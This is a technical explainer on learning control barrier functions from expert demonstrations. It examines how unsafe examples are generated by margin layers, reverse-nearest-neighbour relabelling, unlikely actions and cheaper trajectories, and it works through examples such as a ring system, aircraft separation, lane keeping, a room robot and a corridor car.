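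Some algebra shows what the buffer costs. The covering condition says that $\epsilon_u/L$ is greater than $\delta$, and the condition for accepting whole balls says that $\epsilon_s/L$ is at least $r$. Adding the two gives

$$b > r + \delta .$$

The buffer must be wider than the ball radius and the spacing of the negatives combined. Only denser samples allow a narrower buffer. Larger margins do not help, because multiplying $B$ and all the margins by ten also multiplies $L$ by ten and leaves $b$ unchanged.

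Every demonstrated state whose ball reaches the edge of $D$ therefore falls into the buffer, because there is always a negative within $r+\delta$ of it. A single straight path through a plane consists entirely of such states, so it would leave no safe examples. The demonstrator has to cover a region with some thickness, for example by driving several neighbouring paths.

### A ring in the plane

Robey and colleagues checked all these conditions on a system with two state variables and two actions:

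$$\dot{x}_1 = -x_1 + (x_1^2+1)\,u_1, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = -x_2 + (x_2^2+1)\,u_2 .$$

A state is a failure if either coordinate exceeds 1. If both actions are zero, the coordinates shrink steadily towards zero, so every state that is not already a failure is truly safe.

The main demonstrations follow three circles around the origin, with radii of about 0.267, 0.3 and 0.333 and 80 recorded states each. Shorter runs approach these circles from both sides, moving inwards from radius 0.467 to 0.367 and outwards from 0.133 to 0.233. The negatives lie on two circles, one inside all the data at radius 0.1 and one outside it at radius 0.5. The settings were $\epsilon_s = 0.1$, $\epsilon_u = 0.3$, $r = 0.0167$ and $\delta = 0.0333$.

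With these numbers, the covering condition requires $L$ to be below $0.3/0.0333 = 9$, and accepting whole balls requires it to be at most $0.1/0.0167 = 6$. The short runs start only 0.033 from the circles of negatives, so using their first states as safe examples could require a slope of $0.4/0.033 = 12$, which breaks both limits. Robey and colleagues therefore used only the three full circles as safe examples. These are at least 0.167 from any negative, so a slope of 2.4 is enough, and any function with $L$ between 2.4 and 6 can meet both conditions. After training, they estimated $L$ from the gradient at each sample and found that the conditions held everywhere. (Strictly, the proof needs a bound over the whole neighbourhood of each sample, not the gradient at one point.)

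The learned safe set was a ring from radius 0.233 to about 0.4. A linear descent from the safe examples to the negatives would have put the edges at 0.225 and 0.375, so the result is close to what the spacing and margins alone would give. Because of the buffer, the ring covers only a little over half the area of $D$, which extends from radius about 0.133 to 0.467.

The ring is tiny compared with the true safe set. It covers about 8% of the square from $-1$ to $1$, and the whole square is safe. Even the outer negatives are only halfway to the nearest possible failure, so every negative in the experiment is mislabelled. The guarantee still holds because it concerns only containment in $D$.

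In the same experiment, Robey and colleagues used the learned function in a safety filter while a controller tried to follow circles of various radii. At radius 0.3, the system reproduced the demonstrator's path. On the other circles, the filter drew the system into the ring, even when it started well outside $D$. They regard this as a sign that the function generalises beyond its data, and this pull towards the ring would help a system recover from a disturbance. But any circle of radius below 1 is safe here, so the filter also pulled the system off safe paths.

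### When the hole in the data is safe

The negatives at radius 0.1 surround the origin, where the system comes to rest without any control and which is arguably the safest state. Because $B$ is negative on that circle and zero at the inner edge of the ring, it must have a minimum somewhere in the hole. The gradient is zero there, so no action can change $B$, and the barrier condition fails for every action. If the system reached this state, the filter would have no permitted command to send. This does not contradict the proof, which does not cover the middle of the hole, but an engineer would not want this behaviour.

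Robey and colleagues call the need for artificial unsafe samples in a clearly safe region "perhaps counter-intuitive", and they propose an extension called a *control barrier filter*. It applies when some safe states lie outside the learned safe set and every continuous path from them to a failure passes through that set first. If the learned safe set is a ring around a hole of such states, a system that starts in the hole can move freely until it enters the ring, where the barrier condition keeps it from leaving on the outer side. The inner circle of negatives is therefore unnecessary.

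Before removing the negatives from the hole, the engineer has to know that it contains no failures, and the demonstrations cannot show that. A ring of data can surround a resting point, but the robot in the room also produces a ring, because it drives all the way round an obstacle in the middle. There the hole is the most dangerous part of the room, and removing its negatives would be a serious mistake.

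### Negatives from a known rule

In their larger experiment, Robey and colleagues simulated two aircraft that have to stay at least 0.5 units apart. The state consists of six numbers, a position and a heading for each aircraft. They sampled negatives uniformly from states in which the aircraft were at most 0.55 apart, instead of placing them around the data. They also added safe examples from states in which the aircraft were between 1.5 and 2.5 apart. Both groups follow from the separation rule, which the engineer knew in advance.

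These labels are much better than those in the ring experiment. If the relative positions are spread evenly, about 83% of the negatives violate the rule outright. In the other 17%, the aircraft are just outside the limit, but a violation may already be unavoidable in some of those states because neither aircraft can fly slower than 0.1 units per second.

Robey and colleagues trained one barrier function on 400 runs by an automatic controller and another on flights by people playing a web-based game. They started the aircraft facing each other on a circle of radius 1, where the reference controller alone would have made them collide. Both learned functions prevented collisions from every starting position tested. They were more cautious than a barrier function that other researchers had derived by hand, which let the aircraft pass closer together. These results are good evidence for the loss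 and the safety filter, but little evidence for placing negatives by their distance from the data, because the experiment did not do that.

### The cost of covering the layer

The aircraft example also shows why the covering condition is hard to meet in practice. To cover a region of diameter $R$ with samples at spacing $\delta$ takes on the order of

$$\left(\frac{R}{\delta}\right)^{n}$$

samples, where $n$ is the number of state variables. With 20 cells along each axis, a grid has 400 cells in two dimensions and 64 million in six.

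Sampling only a thin outer layer reduces the number of samples by a smaller proportion in six dimensions than in two. With 20 cells per axis, 76 of the 400 cells in a two-dimensional grid lie on the outside. In six dimensions, about 30 million of the 64 million do, or 47%. The distance from the centre of a cell to its corner also grows with the square root of the number of dimensions, so the six-dimensional grid would need about 35 cells per axis to keep every point as close to a sample as in two dimensions. That raises the total number of cells in the grid to 1.7 billion.

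Robey and colleagues reply that demonstrations usually occupy a small part of the state space, which reduces the diameter of the region to cover. Halving the diameter in six dimensions divides the number of cells by 64, from 64 million to one million, but the number still grows exponentially with the dimension. They verified the conditions of their theorem sample by sample only for the two-dimensional system, and tested the aircraft in simulation.

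The group had the same difficulty in later experiments. *Learning Hybrid Control Barrier Functions from Data*, by Lindemann, Hu and colleagues, extended the method to systems whose state can jump, such as a ball hitting the floor. For the ball, which had two state variables, height and speed, they used 5,000 safe states and placed 4,560 negatives on a grid along the boundary. The learned function kept the ball within its speed limit, slightly more cautiously than a function derived by hand. They also tested a simple two-legged walker with four state variables, the angle and angular speed of each leg. They found the boundary harder to identify in four dimensions, so they did not use a grid. Instead, they counted how many other demonstrated states lay within a fixed distance of each one, and labelled the states with few neighbours as unsafe.

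### Relabelling the outermost demonstrations

Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2024) extended this idea in *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions From Safe Expert Demonstrations*. They note that sampling from the layer is practical only when the layer has a simple shape or a program can quickly tell which states belong to it. Their algorithm finds the demonstrated states at the edge of the data and relabels them, rather than sampling new states outside the data.

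The algorithm finds the edge of the data using *reverse nearest neighbours*. It computes the distance between every pair of demonstrated states, lists the $k$ nearest neighbours of each, and counts how many other states' lists each state appears on. A state at the edge appears on fewer lists than one in the middle, because it has neighbours on only one side, and these often have closer neighbours of their own. The algorithm labels a state unsafe if its count is at or below a threshold $\eta$.

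Take eleven states evenly spaced on a line, with $k=2$. The nearest neighbours of the first state are the second and third, but only the second state has the first on its own list. Counting for all eleven gives

$$1,\;2,\;3,\;2,\;2,\;2,\;2,\;2,\;3,\;2,\;1,$$

so a threshold of 1 picks out exactly the two end points. The average count always equals $k$, which makes it easy to judge whether a particular count is low.

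The earlier method of counting neighbours within a fixed distance can make a thinly covered region inside the data look like its edge. If the demonstrator visits one region a tenth as often as another, states there have about a tenth as many neighbours within that distance, but their reverse counts stay close to $k$ as long as the density changes gradually. Reverse counts are therefore better for finding the outline of the data, although they take more computation. A full table of distances for the room robot's half million readings would have 250 billion entries.

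After relabelling, the algorithm removes the new negatives from the safe examples, drops the remaining safe examples that fall into the buffer, trains the network, and checks the conditions. If they fail, the engineer changes the settings and starts again.

Relabelling demonstrated states as unsafe ensures that the machine can reach every negative, because it has already been there. A sample from a layer might combine a position and a speed that never occur together. However, every relabelled negative is mislabelled, because the demonstrations are assumed to be safe. This moves the learned boundary inside the data instead of just outside it, so the method tends to reject more safe states and accept fewer unsafe ones.

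The method also relabels some of the most useful demonstrations as negatives. Robey and colleagues advise experts to show how to move away from danger, and these recoveries tend to begin at the edge of the data. The loss limits the damage because its third term still includes the recorded actions at relabelled states, so the network learns that these states are outside the set and which action leads back into it.

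However, relabelled states do not automatically form a closed layer. Lindemann and colleagues note that the negatives must fully surround the accepted region, and suggest adding artificial samples near the relabelled states to achieve this. They propose estimating the spacing by measuring the distance from each data point to its nearest negative, then taking either the maximum or the average. The average cannot guarantee coverage, because the proof depends on the largest gap.

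### Lane keeping in a driving simulator

Lindemann and colleagues tested the method in CARLA, a simulator for self-driving cars, where the learned function had to keep a car in its lane by steering. They described the car relative to the lane instead of by its position on a map, which left four state variables: the speed, an internal variable of the speed controller, the sideways distance from the intended path, and the error in heading. An automatic controller with full knowledge of the state supplied the demonstrations by driving through a left turn.

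They set $k=200$ and chose $\eta$ so that 40% of the demonstrated states became negatives. So many states can fit in a thin layer because, in four dimensions, much of the data lies near the edge. If the states filled a box evenly, the outermost 40% would form a shell with a thickness of only 12% of the distance from the centre to a side, compared with 23% in two dimensions.

The function they trained is a *robust output control barrier function*, or ROCBF, which allows for errors in the model of the car and in the estimate of its state. It has to satisfy a stricter barrier condition:

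$$\nabla B(x)\,[\hat f(x)+\hat g(x)u] + \gamma(B(x)) - \|\nabla B(x)\|\,(\Delta_f + \Delta_g\|u\|) - L_c\,\Delta_x \;\ge\; 0 .$$

Here $\hat f$ and $\hat g$ make up the approximate model, $\Delta_f$ and $\Delta_g$ bound its errors, $\Delta_x$ bounds the error in the estimated state $x$, and $L_c$ is the Lipschitz constant of the terms before the last one. The action must leave more margin when the possible errors are larger.

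Lindemann and colleagues first tested the car with exact information about its state. They started it from many combinations of sideways distance and heading error, on both the training course and a course from which they had collected no data, and compared its largest deviation from the path with that of the automatic controller. One run on the new course ended in a collision.

In the second test, a neural network estimated the sideways distance using images from a dashboard camera. The car then deviated further relative to the automatic controller, as expected, because that controller still had the exact state. Lindemann and colleagues allowed for an error of 0.5 in the estimated distance, within an operating range of $-2$ to $2$. The network made larger errors outside that range, but allowing for larger errors made the barrier condition impossible to satisfy. In the paper's first version,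 Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021) allowed for an error of only 0.1.

The theorem's conditions probably did not hold, so the collision does not contradict it. Lindemann and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions are difficult to satisfy for this car, and that they searched over the settings until the behaviour was satisfactory. For example, with a margin of $\epsilon_u = 0.05$ and a function that changes by up to one unit per unit of distance, every state in the layer would need a negative within 0.05. Covering the sideways distance alone would take 40 cells, and this number would be multiplied by the number of cells for each of the other three variables. They report results for only one relabelled share, 40%, so their experiments do not show how the size of the learned safe set, or the number of collisions, depends on that share.

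## Can unlikely actions be used to reach candidate unsafe states?

Placing negatives at a chosen distance from the data requires a meaningful way to measure distance, which camera images do not provide. Castañeda and colleagues avoid this problem by generating negatives through actions. Their algorithm starts from a recorded state, picks an action the demonstrator would be unlikely to take there, and labels the resulting state unsafe. They call the function they train this way an *in-distribution barrier function*, or iDBF, because it is meant to keep the system in states like those in the demonstrations.

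In two simulated tests, a safety filter built on an iDBF prevented almost all collisions. Labelling the states reached by unlikely actions as unsafe makes sense only if the demonstrator avoided those actions because they were dangerous. In one of the tests, the way the data were collected left the demonstrator almost no other reason to avoid them.

### From an unlikely action to a negative

The method begins with *behavioural cloning*, training a network to imitate the demonstrator. Given a state $x$, the network outputs a probability density $\pi_{BC}(u \mid x)$ over actions. This density is a mixture of several bell curves. If the demonstrator sometimes passed an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, a single curve could peak between the two, on the action that leads straight into the obstacle.

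While the barrier function trains, the algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Pick a recorded state $x$.
2. Draw a number of candidate actions at random.
3. Keep each candidate $u$ for which $\pi_{BC}(u \mid x) < \kappa$, where $\kappa$ is a threshold set by the engineer.
4. Use the dynamics model to advance the system by one time step $\Delta t$ under each of these actions, which gives approximately $x^- = x + \Delta t\,[f(x)+g(x)u]$.
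5. Label $x^-$ unsafe and use it in the second term of the training loss.

These steps define the contrastive distribution. It has no known formula, but training the classifier requires only samples from it. Castañeda and colleagues took the idea of training against such samples from noise-contrastive estimation. They advance only one step to keep the negatives close to the data.

If the dynamics model is accurate, the machine can reach every negative directly from a demonstrated state, whereas some samples from a layer may not be directly reachable. The algorithm also needs no grid, but it does need a record of the demonstrator's actions, which a video of someone else's driving would not contain.

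### Negatives in a learned state space

Each image in the two tests has 64 by 64 colour pixels, or 12,288 numbers. Random noise in those numbers looks like television static, and a classifier would learn to reject it without learning anything about obstacles. Castañeda and colleagues therefore compress each image into a short list of numbers, called a *latent state*, and train the barrier function on these latent states.

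Noise is hard to choose in the latent space too. For the robot in the room, the latent state has three numbers, but the robot's position has only two coordinates. The latent states of real images should therefore lie on something like a curved surface, and a random point would almost never be on it. An accurate dynamics model would move the latent state along the surface, so an unlikely action should lead to a point that corresponds to a real position.

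The network that compresses the images, the *encoder*, receives the current image along with the previous latent state and action, because a single image does not show speed. A second network, the *decoder*, reconstructs an image from a latent state. Castañeda and colleagues train both together with the dynamics model, by taking short segments of the recordings and averaging the following loss over every step $k$ of every segment:

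$$w_1\,\|\tilde{x}_{k} - x_{k}\|^2 + w_2\,\|\tilde{I}_{k} - I_{k}\|^2 + w_3\,\|\hat{I}_{k} - I_{k}\|^2 .$$

Here $x_k$ is the encoded state and $\tilde{x}_k$ is the state the dynamics model predicts from the start of the segment. The recorded image is $I_k$, and the decoder reconstructs $\tilde{I}_k$ from $\tilde{x}_k$ and $\hat{I}_k$ from $x_k$. The first term matters most for generating negatives, because it trains the dynamics model to predict the latent state that the encoder would produce from the next real image.

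Once the action model is trained, the encoder, the dynamics model and the barrier function can train at the same time, so the latent states of the demonstrations shift during training, and the negatives shift with them.

A generated negative is a latent state with no corresponding image. When the filter is running, however, it receives latent states that the encoder produces from real images. The negative therefore helps only if the encoder maps real images of unsafe states close to it, and the encoder was never trained on such images. The loss does not prevent the encoder from mapping an image of a robot overlapping the obstacle to almost the same latent state as an image of a robot beside the obstacle.

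### A room and a corridor

The first test used the circular robot, the room with a square obstacle, and the 5,000 collision-free runs of random commands. A simple reference controller ignored the obstacle and drove the robot straight towards a goal at a speed proportional to its distance from the goal. Castañeda and colleagues ran 20 five-second simulations from random starting points to random goals. They measured the collision rate as the share of time that the robot overlapped the obstacle or had its centre outside the room. The rate was 46.72% without a filter and 0.28% with the iDBF filter. The filtered rate is equivalent to an average of 0.014 seconds per run, which is less than one time step.

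In the second test, which used the 450 short recordings of human driving, a simulated car drove around a square corridor using images from its own viewpoint. The reference controller always drove straight ahead at 3.5 metres per second. Over 20 simulations of 50 seconds each, with random starting headings, the car was touching a wall 81.00% of the time without a filter and 1.56% of the time with the iDBF, or about 0.8 seconds per run.

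Castañeda and colleagues compared the iDBF with two simpler filters that each examined 200 random actions at every time step. The action-density filter used the behavioural cloning model directly, choosing the action closest to the reference command among those to which the model assigned a density above a threshold. The ensemble filter used several trained dynamics models and chose the closest action on which the models' predictions agreed. If no action qualified, both filters left the reference command unchanged.

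The table also gives the *cumulative intervention*, a measure of how much each filter interfered with the reference controller.

| Filter | Room: collision rate (%) | Room: intervention | Corridor: collision rate (%) | Corridor: intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.72 | 0 | 81.00 | 0 |
| iDBF | 0.28 | 109.2 | 1.56 | 278.1 |
| Action density, low threshold | 35.60 | 85.6 | 21.94 | 713.8 |
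| Action density, middle threshold | 13.86 | 146.4 | 14.44 | 726.7 |
| Action density, high threshold | 2.48 | 189.1 | 8.78 | 750.8 |
| Ensemble, low threshold | 43.92 | 150.2 | 78.74 | 28.7 |
| Ensemble, middle threshold | 43.82 | 94.5 | 78.60 | 42.8 |
| Ensemble, high threshold | 42.88 | 52.7 | 81.50 | 208.9 |

In the corridor, even the most lenient action-density filter interfered 2.6 times as much as the iDBF filter and had 14 times its collision rate. Both methods use the same information about actions, but the action-density filter forbids an unusual action wherever it occurs, while the iDBF filter allows one as long as $B$ does not fall too fast. The iDBF filter therefore gives a car well inside the learned safe set more freedom than one near the edge.

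Castañeda and colleagues trained the action-density filter's model on the simulator's true state, which gives that filter an advantage in one respect. They describe the model as the same one that generates the negatives. If so, the iDBF also benefited from true states during training, although its filter used only images afterwards.

The ensemble filter barely reduced collisions at any threshold. In the room, this is probably because the robot responds to a command the same way everywhere, so the models' predictions should differ little near the obstacle. In the corridor, the filter interfered least at its strictest setting, perhaps because often no action qualified and the robot executed the reference command.

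These measurements provide little information about false rejections. The intervention score combines necessary and unnecessary corrections, and a reference controller that drives into walls needs many. Castañeda and colleagues chose the collision rate as a proxy for leaving the training distribution because none of the training runs contained a collision, but this rate doesn't count cases where the robot strays into unfamiliar open space.

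### Why is an action rare?

The car in the earlier example travels at 20 metres per second and needs 25 metres to stop. It covers 1 metre in one time step of 0.05 seconds. If the demonstrator always brakes at the last moment, the brakes are always fully on at 25.5 metres from the wall. Not braking there is a rare action, and it takes the car to 24.5 metres, where a crash is certain, so the state is correctly labelled as a negative.

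Now suppose the demonstrator prefers a comfortable stop and always starts braking 60 metres from the wall. Not braking there is just as rare, but it takes the car to 59 metres, with 34 metres to spare, so this safe state is mislabelled as unsafe. The action model cannot distinguish the two cases, because both drivers always brake at the point in question and the recordings do not include their reasons.

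A rare action can even lead to a state that the demonstrator often visits. Suppose a robot that can move in any direction always circles an obstacle clockwise at a constant speed. Reversing is very unlikely under the action model, but one step in reverse returns the robot to its previous position. The algorithm labels that position unsafe even though it is in the demonstration data.

The room data largely avoid these problems, because the commands were random until Castañeda and colleagues discarded the runs with collisions. If $\pi_0(u)$ is the original distribution of commands, Bayes' rule gives the distribution in the remaining data as

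$$\pi(u \mid x, \text{kept}) = \pi_0(u)\,\frac{P(\text{kept} \mid x, u)}{P(\text{kept} \mid x)} .$$

If $\pi_0$ is uniform, an action is rare only to the extent that it makes a collision during the rest of the run more likely, because the robot had no goal that would also make some actions rare.

Suppose each component of the velocity is random between $-1$ and 1 metre per second, so the robot moves at most 2 centimetres per step along each axis. At 1 centimetre from a wall, commands towards it at more than half speed never appear in the data. At 10 centimetres, with 50 steps of the run left, a full-speed command towards the wall is about one-eighth less common than average. At 30 centimetres, the difference is less than 0.1%. If $\kappa$ is half the average density, an ideal action model produces negatives only within about 3 centimetres of a wall. Some of these negatives would still be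 mislabelled, because the robot can stop instantly, but the error would be tiny.

The person driving in the corridor had a task, so the same argument does not apply. In a straight section, a driver in the middle has no reason to steer left or right, so a slight swerve is rare even though it is harmless. In *V-OCBF*, Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025) make the related criticism that relying on the likelihood of actions restricts the method's coverage when the demonstrations miss part of the true safe set. The low collision rate shows that staying near the person's driving was enough to avoid the walls, but not that the negatives were labelled correctly.

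### One step and the spacing of the data

In the room, half a million readings over 65 square metres are about 1.1 centimetres apart. A step of 2 centimetres is longer than that, so a negative in open space would have about ten recorded safe states within 2 centimetres. Safe and unsafe labels would be mixed together there, and the classifier's output would depend on their weighted densities.

Yang and Sibai encountered this problem with the same kind of robot. The iDBF did not accurately recover the obstacle. They attribute this to dense demonstrations in a low-dimensional space, where the same region receives both safe and unsafe labels. Their demonstrator was always heading for a goal, so it rarely took other harmless actions anywhere in the area. That may explain why the method failed there but worked in the room, where the data were also dense but the commands were random.

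Yang and Sibai expect less overlap in high-dimensional spaces. Half a million points spread over a six-dimensional box with sides of 10 units are about 1.1 units apart, so a step of 0.02 units would rarely end near another point. Tabbara and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, give a similar explanation for why the iDBF did better with images than with positions in their navigation tests.

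A negative always lies one step from the safe state that produced it, however far apart the recordings are. With both margins at 0.1, $B$ must fall by 0.2 over that step, so a 2-centimetre step requires a slope of 10 per metre. A network limited to shallower slopes cannot fit both labels. Doubling the camera's frame rate would halve the step and double the required slope, even though the robot and the obstacle were the same.

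A longer step would reduce the overlap and reach more states that are actually dangerous. Suppose the car in the corridor is 1 metre from the side wall, travelling parallel to it at 3.5 metres per second, and swerves towards it by turning at 1 radian per second. After one step of 0.05 seconds the car has moved less than half a centimetre sideways, and it would need about 16 steps to reach the wall. But over 16 steps the dynamics model's errors accumulate, and the gap between the demonstrations and the negatives grows, which leaves the boundary less constrained. The engineer would also still be guessing that the final state is unsafe, unless they knew where the wall was.

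### Setting the density threshold

If $\kappa$ is too low, no candidate qualifies and the barrier function can accept everything. If it is too high, the algorithm also labels the results of ordinary actions as unsafe. Tabbara and Sibai found that large values, such as 0.1, often produced a function with the same value at every state unless they also adjusted the weights and margins of the loss. In the extreme case, where they labelled the result of every random action unsafe, the filter did worse on average than no filter.

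A suitable value of $\kappa$ is hard to guess because $\kappa$ is a density, so its size depends on the units. Changing two velocity commands from metres per second to centimetres per second divides the density by 10,000. Even with fixed units, the best value can vary widely. For three models of the same simulated swimming robot, Tabbara and Sibai selected thresholds of $10^{-6}$, $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-12}$. Castañeda and colleagues do not report the value they used to generate negatives or the number of candidate actions.

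A single threshold also treats consistent and varied behaviour differently. Suppose a driver's steering angle follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02 radians on a straight road and 0.5 radians at an open junction, and let $\kappa = 1$. On the straight road, the density peaks at about 20, and any angle more than 0.05 radians from the driver's average counts as unlikely. At the junction, the density peaks at 0.8, so even the driver's most common action counts as unlikely. An engineer could avoid this by setting the threshold separately in each state, for example at the density that 99% of the driver's actions exceed.

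On the straight road, lowering $\kappa$ makes little difference. If the candidates are spread evenly within 0.5 radians on either side of the average, 90% of them qualify at $\kappa = 1$ and 84% at $\kappa = 0.01$. The driver is so consistent there that nearly every random action produces a negative, whether or not the action is dangerous.

The shape of the action model can also make common actions look rare. If the demonstrator's speeds are spread evenly between $-1$ and 1, a single bell curve fitted to them gives full speed only 22% of the density of standing still, although both are equally common. A mixture of several curves reduces this error, but a density threshold still selects actions at the edge of the data, where the model's estimates are least certain.

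### Errors in the learned dynamics

The algorithm uses the dynamics model to predict the results of unlikely actions, but the model was trained only on the demonstrator's actions. It represents an action's effect as $g(x)u$, which is proportional to the action, so if the demonstrator tried a range of actions in similar states, the model can estimate $g$ well and extrapolate. But if the driver always steered within 0.02 radians of straight ahead, an error in $g$ that shifts the prediction by 1 millimetre at 0.02 radians shifts it by 25 millimetres at 0.5 radians. The negative may then be a state that no action leads to, while the state the car would actually enter has no label.

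Tayal and colleagues used a different kind of barrier function to measure how much training through a learned model reduces safety. A simulated ground vehicle had to avoid an obstacle. When the barrier function was trained directly on recorded transitions, 98.28% of runs were safe, compared with 94.64% when it was trained on a dynamics model's predictions. They attribute the drop to actions outside the recorded range. Their filter used learned dynamics in both cases, so the difference came from training.

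More varied data would improve the model. In *Latent Policy Barrier*, Sun and Song (2025) train the part of their system that imitates the expert on expert demonstrations alone, but train its dynamics model on runs of an imperfect controller as well. The dynamics model can then learn from mistakes without the robot being taught to imitate them. Collecting this data requires letting a robot make those mistakes, which may be unacceptable for a car on a public road.

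An accurate model would still not provide a guarantee. Castañeda and colleagues acknowledge that their training encourages the barrier conditions only at a finite set of points, so they cannot prove that any particular set is invariant (that the filter can always keep the system inside it) or that the filter will keep the system in distribution. The covering argument of Robey and colleagues does not supply these proofs, because it needs negatives throughout a closed layer, and one-step negatives appear only where the random candidates happen to lead. An engineer who sees no negatives along some stretch of the boundary cannot tell whether the demonstrator's usual actions there were safe or the algorithm drew too few candidates.

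## When can a generated trajectory be known to be unsafe?

A demonstrator may avoid an action because it is dangerous or because it is pointless, and a model of the demonstrator's actions does not distinguish between these reasons. In 2018, Chou and colleagues resolved this ambiguity by assuming that the demonstrator minimised a known objective, such as travel time. Any trajectory with a lower value of that objective must then have been forbidden, because otherwise the demonstrator would have chosen it. This proves that the trajectory as a whole is unsafe, but not which part of it is, and the proof holds only if the engineer has specified the right objective.

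### Why a cheaper trajectory must be unsafe

Let $\xi$ be a trajectory, meaning the full sequence of states and actions from a start to a goal, and let $c(\xi)$ be its cost. The engineer knows the dynamics, the limits on the actions, the start and the goal, but not the failure set. Suppose the demonstration $\xi^*$ is the cheapest trajectory that satisfies these known constraints and also avoids the failure set. Now take any trajectory in

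$$\mathcal{T} = \{\,\xi : \xi \text{ satisfies the known constraints and } c(\xi) < c(\xi^*)\,\}.$$

A generated trajectory with a lower cost than every allowed trajectory must enter the failure set at least once, because if it avoided the failure set, it would itself be allowed.

For example, suppose a robot moves across a floor from $(-1,0)$ to $(1,0)$ in two steps, and its cost is the sum of the squared step lengths. Only the recorded positions have to be safe, as in the discrete-time examples of Chou and colleagues. Only the middle position $w$ is free, so the cost is $2\|w\|^2 + 2$. The direct route through the origin has a cost of 2, but the demonstrator goes through $(0, 0.8)$ at a cost of 3.28. Every middle position less than 0.8 metres from the origin would have had a lower cost, so this single demonstration places a disc of about 2 square metres in the failure set.

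The proof fails if the demonstrator did not minimise the assumed cost. The robot in the room moved at random, so the method does not apply to its data. The driver who starts braking 60 metres from the wall was minimising more than travel time. An engineer who assumes that only time matters will find that later braking takes less time and wrongly conclude that it is unsafe. If the assumed cost also includes comfort, later braking no longer has a lower cost, so the method does not label it unsafe.

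The demonstration must also be the best of all allowed trajectories, not just better than its neighbours. If a driver passes a tree on the left when passing on the right would be shorter and equally safe, the argument wrongly implies that passing on the right is unsafe.

### Sampling cheaper trajectories

Random actions rarely reach the goal, let alone at a lower cost than an expert's. Chou and colleagues therefore use *hit-and-run sampling*, which treats a whole trajectory as one point in a space with many dimensions and moves around inside $\mathcal{T}$:

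1. Start from a trajectory in $\mathcal{T}$.
2. Choose a random direction $r$ in the space of trajectories.
3. Find how far one can move along $r$, forwards and backwards, before leaving $\mathcal{T}$.
4. Jump to a random point on that segment and repeat from step 2.

In the limit, the samples cover $\mathcal{T}$ uniformly.

Step 3 is easiest when the dynamics are linear, $x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t$, and the cost is quadratic, $c(\xi) = \xi^\top V \xi$. Leaving aside the limits on the actions, $\mathcal{T}$ is then an ellipsoid, and the ends of the segment are the two solutions for $\beta$ of

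$$(\xi + \beta r)^\top V (\xi + \beta r) = \xi^{*\top} V \xi^* .$$

In the two-step example, the ellipsoid is the disc of radius 0.8. From the origin, a sideways direction gives $\beta = \pm 0.8$.

A random direction usually produces states that do not follow from the actions. To correct this, Chou and colleagues construct a matrix $D$ that recomputes each state from the state and action before it. Applying it $T-1$ times makes a trajectory of $T$ states consistent, so they replace $V$ by $(D^{T-1})^\top V D^{T-1}$ and again solve a quadratic equation. They discard samples whose actions exceed the limits, and add to the cost a large penalty for missing the goal.

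If the cost is convex but not quadratic, a numerical search finds the ends of the segment. With nonlinear dynamics, the line may pass in and out of $\mathcal{T}$ several times. In that case, the algorithm tries a random step along the line. If the step lands outside $\mathcal{T}$, the algorithm shortens the range on that side and tries again. The samples still become uniform in the limit, but more slowly. On a laptop, Chou and colleagues needed 11.5 minutes to sample 300,000 trajectories for a robot that can move freely in a plane, and two hours to sample 10,000 for a steered car.

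### Which state broke the constraint?

If a lower-cost trajectory has $T$ states and its start and goal are safe, then at least one of the $T-2$ states between them is a failure. The second term of the training loss would label all of them unsafe, which could mislabel many safe states.

A grid with $G$ cells has $2^G$ possible failure sets. A lower-cost trajectory through $T$ different cells rules out only the $2^{G-T+2}$ sets in which every intermediate cell is safe. On a 25-cell grid, a trajectory through seven different cells therefore rules out one in 32 of the possible failure sets.

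The algorithm can identify unsafe states more precisely by changing fewer states of a demonstration. If it moves only one state and still lowers the cost, the moved state must be the unsafe one. This rules out half of the candidates. When the cost is a sum over time steps, replacing a segment with a lower-cost one lowers the cost of the whole trajectory, so the algorithm can sample short segments separately. The dynamics must permit the change, however. A steered car cannot jump sideways for one step and then return to its path, and if only one sequence of actions connects the ends of a segment, that segment yields no unsafe examples.

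An integer program then combines the evidence. It assigns each cell $z$ a value $O(z)$, which is 1 if the cell is a failure and 0 if it is safe, such that

$$\sum_{z \in \text{demonstration}} O(z) = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{z \in \text{cheaper trajectory}} O(z) \ge 1$$

for every demonstration and every cheaper trajectory. Usually many assignments satisfy these conditions. To find out what the data establish, Chou and colleagues force each unvisited cell in turn to be safe and check whether any solution remains. If none does, the cell must be a failure. To obtain a single map instead, they choose the solution that best fits a prior preference, such as neighbouring cells having the same value.

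These labels show which states are in the failure set, but not which are in the true safe set. The car travelling at 20 metres per second, 24.5 metres from the wall, has not yet failed. The engineer still has to use the dynamics to work out which states make failure certain.

### Counting the candidates on a grid

The 5 by 5 grid with the hidden U-shaped region is small enough to list every route better than the demonstrated one. The demonstrator can step to any neighbouring cell, including diagonally. The table gives the number of possible forbidden regions left after each demonstration. Each newly crossed cell halves this number, so the number of cells crossed can be calculated from the counts.

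| Demonstrations | Cells crossed | Candidates left, safe routes only | Candidates left, with cheaper routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 13 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 15 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 17 | 256 | 3 |

After one demonstration, the lower-cost routes eliminate about 96% of the candidates that the safe route left. From the second demonstration on, they reduce the number of candidates left by the safe routes by a constant factor of about 85. This suggests that the last two demonstrations helped only by crossing four more safe cells, and that their lower-cost alternatives added no information.

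A region that forbids all eight cells left uncrossed after four demonstrations satisfies every condition, because forbidding more cells can never make a more efficient route safe. The three remaining candidates are this region and two others that each leave out a different one of the eight cells. So six cells are certainly forbidden, and at least one of the other two is as well. Chou and colleagues explain that no task has a more efficient route that passes through only one of those two cells, so further demonstrations of this kind cannot show whether both are forbidden or only one.

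Lower-cost routes therefore never show that an unvisited cell is safe. They can supply correct negatives, but reducing false rejections requires more demonstrations or an assumption about the shape of the failure set.

### Only the outer shell is learnable

Chou and colleagues also prove that, however many demonstrations the method has, it can prove that a state is a failure only if that state lies within $\Delta x$ of the boundary of the failure set. Here $\Delta x$ is the most that the state can change in one time step.

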